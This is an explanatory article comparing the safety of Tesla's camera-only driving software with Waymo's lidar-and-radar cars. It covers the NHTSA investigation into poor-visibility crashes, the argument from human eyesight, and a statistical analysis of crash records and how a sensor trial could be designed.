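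Tesla estimated that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. This does not establish that the update would have prevented those three, and it implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six. In the document that opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA extends its concern to the updated system. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million, and includes six more incidents that may be related. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it lacked the same information about "photon counting", which Tesla had said would solve the problem of glare.

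### "Radar Saves Us"

During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA calls the document "particularly relevant" to changes in the detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone, and asks for the related emails, test records and safety assessments.

The contents are not public. Electrek's writer expects an analysis showing that radar detects what cameras miss, but that is a guess from the title, which would also fit a proposal that Tesla tested and rejected. NHTSA also requested any tests in reduced visibility from before and after the 2021 switch to cameras. These may be more useful evidence, since they would allow a comparison that the complaints about phantom braking could not. The agency also asked for the farthest distance at which the system detects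 and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

Several of NHTSA's requests concern the trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why Tesla made these changes and requests any safety studies. It also asks how many correct alarms, false alarms and misses the detection system produced, and whether Tesla's efforts to reduce unnecessary braking led to more missed hazards.

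The inquiry covers only some driving in poor visibility. The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that "the vehicle cannot clear", such as fog, dust or glare that stops the system from classifying what lies ahead. A footnote explains that wipers may clear ordinary rain, and that headlights may deal with darkness and exposure adjustments with some light sources. The count may therefore exclude crashes on dark roads or in ordinary rain, even though depth networks make much larger errors at night than by day.

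Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the 2021 comparison and the individual crashes. By the end of October, there appears to have been no public version of the reply, no recall and no closure of the case.

Much of the reply may stay confidential. An earlier answer has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla has also requested confidentiality for information about 22 reported incidents in one *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) and about eight in another (2026).

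NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. For this case, that would mean finishing by about September 2027, so it was probably still open in December 2026. The agency must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*).

### What nine crashes can show

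Nine crashes are enough to establish that the warning system can fail in ordinary glare, fog or dust, and that a driver may learn of the problem too late. A reliable estimate of how often this happens would require knowing how many miles Tesla's customers drove with FSD in such conditions. Nine crashes in 50 million miles would be one every 5.6 million miles, but nine in 5 million miles would be ten times that rate.

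The count of nine crashes is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. The count also depends on chance, since a process that produces nine crashes in one period could easily have produced five or fifteen. People and cars with radar also crash in fog and glare, and without their crash rates in the same conditions, we cannot conclude from the nine crashes that cameras alone are more dangerous.

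NHTSA has asked Tesla for the miles driven each month since July 2024, separately for each model and for FSD, Autopilot and manual driving. The fatal crash happened before July 2024. NHTSA also did not ask Tesla to separate the miles by weather or light, so even a complete answer would not show the crash rate in poor visibility.

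## The argument from human drivers, and the crash records

Advocates of cameras also have an argument that does not depend on crash counts. Karpathy gave a version of it at Tesla's Autonomy Day in 2019:

1. People drive with two eyes and a brain, and without lidar or radar.
2. Cameras record at least as much as eyes do.
3. A neural network can learn to interpret images as well as a brain does.
4. A car with cameras and a network can therefore drive as well as a person.

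The argument leaves open whether a driverless car only has to match people or has to be much safer.

### Cameras and eyes

A person with normal (20/20) vision can separate details a sixtieth of a degree apart, and a camera would need about 60 pixels per degree to match that. The 8-megapixel camera described earlier has 32, equivalent to roughly 20/40 vision, the minimum most US states require for an ordinary driving licence. However, the eye is sharp only in a patch about two degrees wide, so a driver has to look straight at a distant pedestrian to see them clearly, while a car's cameras record every direction all the time.

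An automotive camera that combines several exposures can cover a brightness range of about a million to one, which is probably wider than the eye can handle at any one moment. Over several minutes, however, the eye adapts to a far wider range, and a driver facing a low sun can fold down the visor.

In the dark, the two gather similar amounts of light. A pupil 6 millimetres wide has an area of 28 square millimetres. The eye adds up light for about a tenth of a second and uses about a tenth of what arrives. A camera lens with an opening 3.75 millimetres wide has an area of 11 square millimetres, and the sensor might use 60% of the light during an exposure of a thirtieth of a second. Multiplying area, time and efficiency gives

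eye: 28 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.28

camera: 11 × 0.033 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22

These are round numbers, and colour filters reduce the camera's share, but neither has an overwhelming advantage.

A driver can lean to look around a pillar or a dirty patch of windshield, which a fixed camera cannot do. But eyes are poor at measuring distance. They sit about 6.5 centimetres apart, and in good conditions a person can notice a difference of about 20 arcseconds (a 180th of a degree) between the two views. By the triangulation formula, this corresponds to an error of 0.6 metres at 20 metres and 15 metres at 100. People must therefore judge long distances mostly from size, position on the road and motion, much as a camera network does. This supports the camera-only case, because it means ordinary driving does not require lidar's accuracy.

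### Networks and brains

Human driving shows that images of roughly this quality contain enough information to drive as safely as people do. The lowest error rate possible with eyes is therefore no higher than the human rate, but this does not show how close any particular network comes to that limit.

A learner driver may need fewer than 100 hours of practice, but already has at least 15 years of experience with solid objects, so someone who has never seen an overturned truck still knows not to drive into one. The software in the Tesla that hit a crossing trailer in Florida had been trained to recognize vehicles only from behind.

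Networks also have advantages over brains, such as being able to react faster. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to a hazard and software takes 0.5, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 30 metres less before the software brakes. The software could therefore detect the hazard from 30 metres closer than the driver and still stop the car in the same place.

### Why people crash

Optimists about automated driving often rely on the figure that driver error is the critical reason for about 94% of US crashes. The Washington Traffic Safety Commission repeats this figure in a document on automated vehicles. The critical reason is the last failure in the chain of events before a crash, so the figure includes both drivers who did not see a hazard and drivers who saw it but misjudged it.

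The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research organisation, tried to separate perception errors from other causes of crashes. It reviewed more than 5,000 crashes from a national NHTSA survey, in all of which a vehicle was towed away and an ambulance was called. *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) reports that 23% involved only errors of sensing and perceiving. Another 10% involved incapacitated drivers, such as those who were drunk or asleep. Planning errors, such as speeding or following too closely, contributed to about 40%. The researchers concluded that cars with perfect perception that otherwise drove like people would prevent only about a third of crashes.

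Even the 23% overstates how often drivers crash because they can't see well enough, since the category includes distraction and late recognition as well as blocked or poor visibility. NHTSA's 2015 summary of the survey listed glare, fog, rain or snow as the critical reason in well under 1% of crashes. That figure understates the role of poor visibility, because NHTSA assigned only one reason per crash, and a driver who went too fast in fog counted as having made a bad decision. The survey also dates from 2005 to 2007, before most drivers had smartphones to distract them.

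Most people who crash could have seen the hazard in time. A camera-only car could therefore be much safer than the average driver without seeing any better, if it eliminated distraction, drunk driving and speeding.

### Dolgov's reply

Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov accepted part of the human-driver argument in his 2026 talk at Startup School. He called human eyesight a "proof of existence" and said cameras alone were a reasonable choice for matching human performance or building a driver-assistance product, Slashdot reports. But he said "weak sensing" leads to "a safety curve that flattens out way too early" if the goal is a car far safer than human drivers. He described progress as a "ladder of nines", in which each step, such as from 99.9% to 99.99% reliability, cuts failures tenfold.

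A hypothetical example shows how the curve could flatten. Suppose that 95 of every 100 crashes by human drivers come from inattention or bad judgement, and five from hazards that no human eye could have seen in time. Better software would prevent more and more of the 95. Cameras that see like eyes would prevent none of the other five, but suppose that adding lidar and radar would prevent four of them.

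| Inattention and judgement crashes avoided | Crashes left, cameras only | Crashes left, cameras with lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| 99% | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 99.9% | 5.1 | 1.1 |

The camera-only car levels off near five and the other near one, but the camera-only car is still almost 20 times safer than human drivers.

Five is an invented number, and Dolgov's claim depends on the real one. A car can also lower the real number by driving more slowly in fog. Slashdot's report of the talk contains no data. Camera-only detectors in the nuScenes results have trailed fused ones by about 10 points since 2023, but a detection score is not a crash rate, and both kinds of detector were still improving. The best support for the claim comes from K-Radar's snow and fog drives, in some of which the camera image showed no objects at all. This shows that a limit exists in extreme conditions,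 but not that it is high enough to matter across all driving. Waymo could test the claim by plotting simulated crashes for successive versions of its software, with and without lidar and radar, but it has not published such a curve.

Fortune (2026) cites evidence that people hold self-driving cars to a higher safety standard than human drivers, so matching the human record might not be enough to win public trust.

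### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with police records from the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Its rate of crashes with any reported injury was 82% lower than the human rate. Waymo assumes that drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, which raises the human rate. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

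The benefits differ by type of crash. Waymo's cars injured someone in seven crashes with pedestrians, where the human rate would predict 93, and in two single-vehicle crashes, where it would predict 72. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of a predicted 169.

In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger describe an independent check by the IIHS. They read the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. A crash counted if an airbag deployed, for example, but usually not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, only 22% qualified (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo had 64 of these while driving without a human driver, in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per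 million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years. Allowing for chance, 64 crashes are consistent with a rate between about 1.0 and 1.6 per million miles.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. Better forward perception can plausibly help a car avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, but a car's sensors can't control whether the driver behind is paying attention.

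Austin was the exception, with a crash rate 4% above that of human drivers. Waymo had only just begun operating there, so one or two crashes could decide the result. If it had driven half a million miles, two crashes would have matched the human rate. By June 2026 it had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers. The IIHS used a different measure, but the later figure suggests that the early result came from the small sample.

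Critics object mainly to the benchmark. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) points out that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human benchmark far too low, and adds that San Francisco's smaller reduction of 35% may reflect inconsistent judgements about which crashes are reportable. Waymo has compared its software with a model of an attentive, sober driver, but the crash rate of such drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. One bias works against Waymo, because the IIHS counted every Waymo crash that should have been reported but only the human crashes that were. About half of human crashes go unreported.

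TechSpot also notes that a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark, although lidar and radar need no daylight. That alone does not show that Waymo's cars are worse at night, because a taxi fleet may drive more of its miles after dark, and the records do not divide the miles by time of day.

### Tesla's crash record

Tesla publishes weekly mileage for its driverless taxis, and its crashes appear in federally required reports. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) dates the first million miles to early September 2026 and attributes them to the whole robotaxi service, not just the Cybercab.

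An analyst's newsletter, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), counts 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles up to the end of September. The table compares this with two earlier counts from when the cars still carried safety monitors, one from Electrek and one from EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for each crash rate.

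| Period | Safety monitor | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To autumn 2025 | Aboard | 4 | 250,000 | 16 | 4–41 |
| To early 2026 | Aboard | 14 | About 800,000 | 18 | 10–29 |
| January to September 2026 | None | 24 | Nearly 2 million | 12 | 8–18 |

The ranges overlap too much to tell whether the cars improved. There were three driverless crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September, but mileage was also growing quickly.

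Later mileage figures are less clear. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's cars drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in the week ending October 18, while Waymo averaged 406,000 a week there from April to June. Nationally, Tesla's best week was 558,000 miles, and Waymo averaged 3.9 million a week. On December 2 Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) notes that the total may include supervised driving. If Tesla's weekly driverless mileage had grown by 10% a week after its October record, the total would have been only about 8 million by then.

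In July 2026 Ashok Elluswamy cited Tesla's 380,000 driverless miles with "zero notable incidents" as evidence that a car can drive safely with just cameras, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. He said the only reported incidents involved other vehicles hitting stationary Teslas, according to Smart Cities Dive. Even a record with no crashes would be weak evidence over that distance. At the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, human drivers would average about 1.5 crashes in 380,000 miles and would have none about one time in five.

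The later reports describe other kinds of crash. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, lists robotaxis that hit poles and dumpsters while remote operators were driving, a car that crossed a sidewalk and dropped off the kerb at 3 miles per hour, and a Cybercab that another vehicle hit from behind. Four of the eight Cybercab crashes happened with a human supervisor in the car. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a crash report from Dallas in which the car drove over a pothole at 29 miles per hour and a rider reportedly sought medical care afterward. Recognising a pothole is a perception task, and lidar might have measured its depth, but the report does not record whether the car detected it.

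### Why the rates cannot be ranked

*Crash definitions.* Waymo's own rate varies almost a thousandfold depending on what counts as a crash.

| What counts | Period | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every federal report | To autumn 2025 | About 10 | No equivalent |
| Crashes people would report to police | 2021–2024 | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Any reported injury | To June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 |
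| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | To June 2026 | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | To June 2026 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The first row comes from Electrek's count of 1,267 reports in 125 million miles. It is the closest match for Tesla's 12 per million and falls within Tesla's range of 8 to 18. But a 2025 rule change removed many trivial incidents from the reports. Most of Waymo's reports predate the change, while all of Tesla's driverless crashes came after it, so Waymo's current rate on the same definition is probably lower. Some of the Waymo reports may also involve cars with a human driver aboard.

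Comparing Tesla's reports with ordinary police statistics is worse. EVXL and TechSpot compare them with a human average of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, which appears to count crashes rather than the vehicles in them. By Waymo's figures for 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles crashed per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. The fair human figure for a single fleet is therefore about one crashed vehicle per 300,000 miles, and it still excludes bumps that no one would report to the police. If 22% of Tesla's 24 crashes met the IIHS's standard, as in its earlier data, Tesla would have had about five such crashes, or 2.6 per million miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could be below Waymo's or above the human one.

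Human crash rates vary by place and time. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Most of Tesla's robotaxis drive in Texas and Florida. Tesla's Austin service now runs all night, but it used to stop at 11 p.m., which kept its cars off the road during the hours when cameras have the most trouble and human crash rates are highest.

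According to Motorhead, a person was steering the car remotely in five of Tesla's 43 robotaxi crashes, three of which happened after the cars went driverless. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took over. Motorhead found no remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another US robotaxi company. These five crashes are weak evidence of how well Tesla's network perceives, but they do include situations that it could not handle. The reports leave out every remote takeover that ended safely, so nobody outside Tesla can calculate how risky takeovers are.

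Waymo's cars carry detailed maps, which can show where the road edge is even when a sensor misses it. Its software has also been operating without human drivers for many more years. If Waymo's cars prove safer, the sensors may be only part of the reason.

Serious crashes matter most but are the rarest, and Tesla's cars have driven too few miles to show that they have fewer of them than human drivers. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so Tesla's cars would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that their rate is lower. At 558,000 miles a week, that would take about half a year. Showing that they match Waymo's rate of about one per 90 million miles would take about 270 million miles without one.

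Tesla also publishes collision rates for supervised Full Self-Driving in customers' cars, which have covered far more miles. Tesla compares these rates with a baseline from federal crash and mileage data, but the supervising driver prevents an unknown number of crashes.

### A test that would isolate the sensors

The cleanest test would use one company's cars. Engineers would train the same software twice on the same drives, once with all the sensors and once with cameras alone, then randomly assign the two versions to identical cars driving the same streets at the same hours. The maps, the planning software and the rules for remote help would stay the same.

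Such a trial needs a great deal of driving. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 95% confidence, each version must drive about

n = 7.84·(r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

million miles, where r₁ and r₂ are the two crash rates per million miles. If removing lidar and radar doubled Waymo's rate from 1.28 to 2.56, each version would need 18 million miles, and Waymo's fleet could finish in about ten weeks. If removing them raised the rate by a quarter, to 1.6, each version would need 220 million miles, and the trial would take more than two years. It would also put passengers in cars that the company itself believes to be less safe.

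Waymo could avoid the risk by running the camera-only version in the background on cars that the full system drives, and counting how often it misses a hazard or misjudges its position by a dangerous margin. Engineers could then replay those moments in simulation to estimate how many would have ended in a crash. Tesla cannot run the same test on its taxis because they lack lidar and radar, but it could fit those sensors to a small test fleet. Neither company has published such a comparison.
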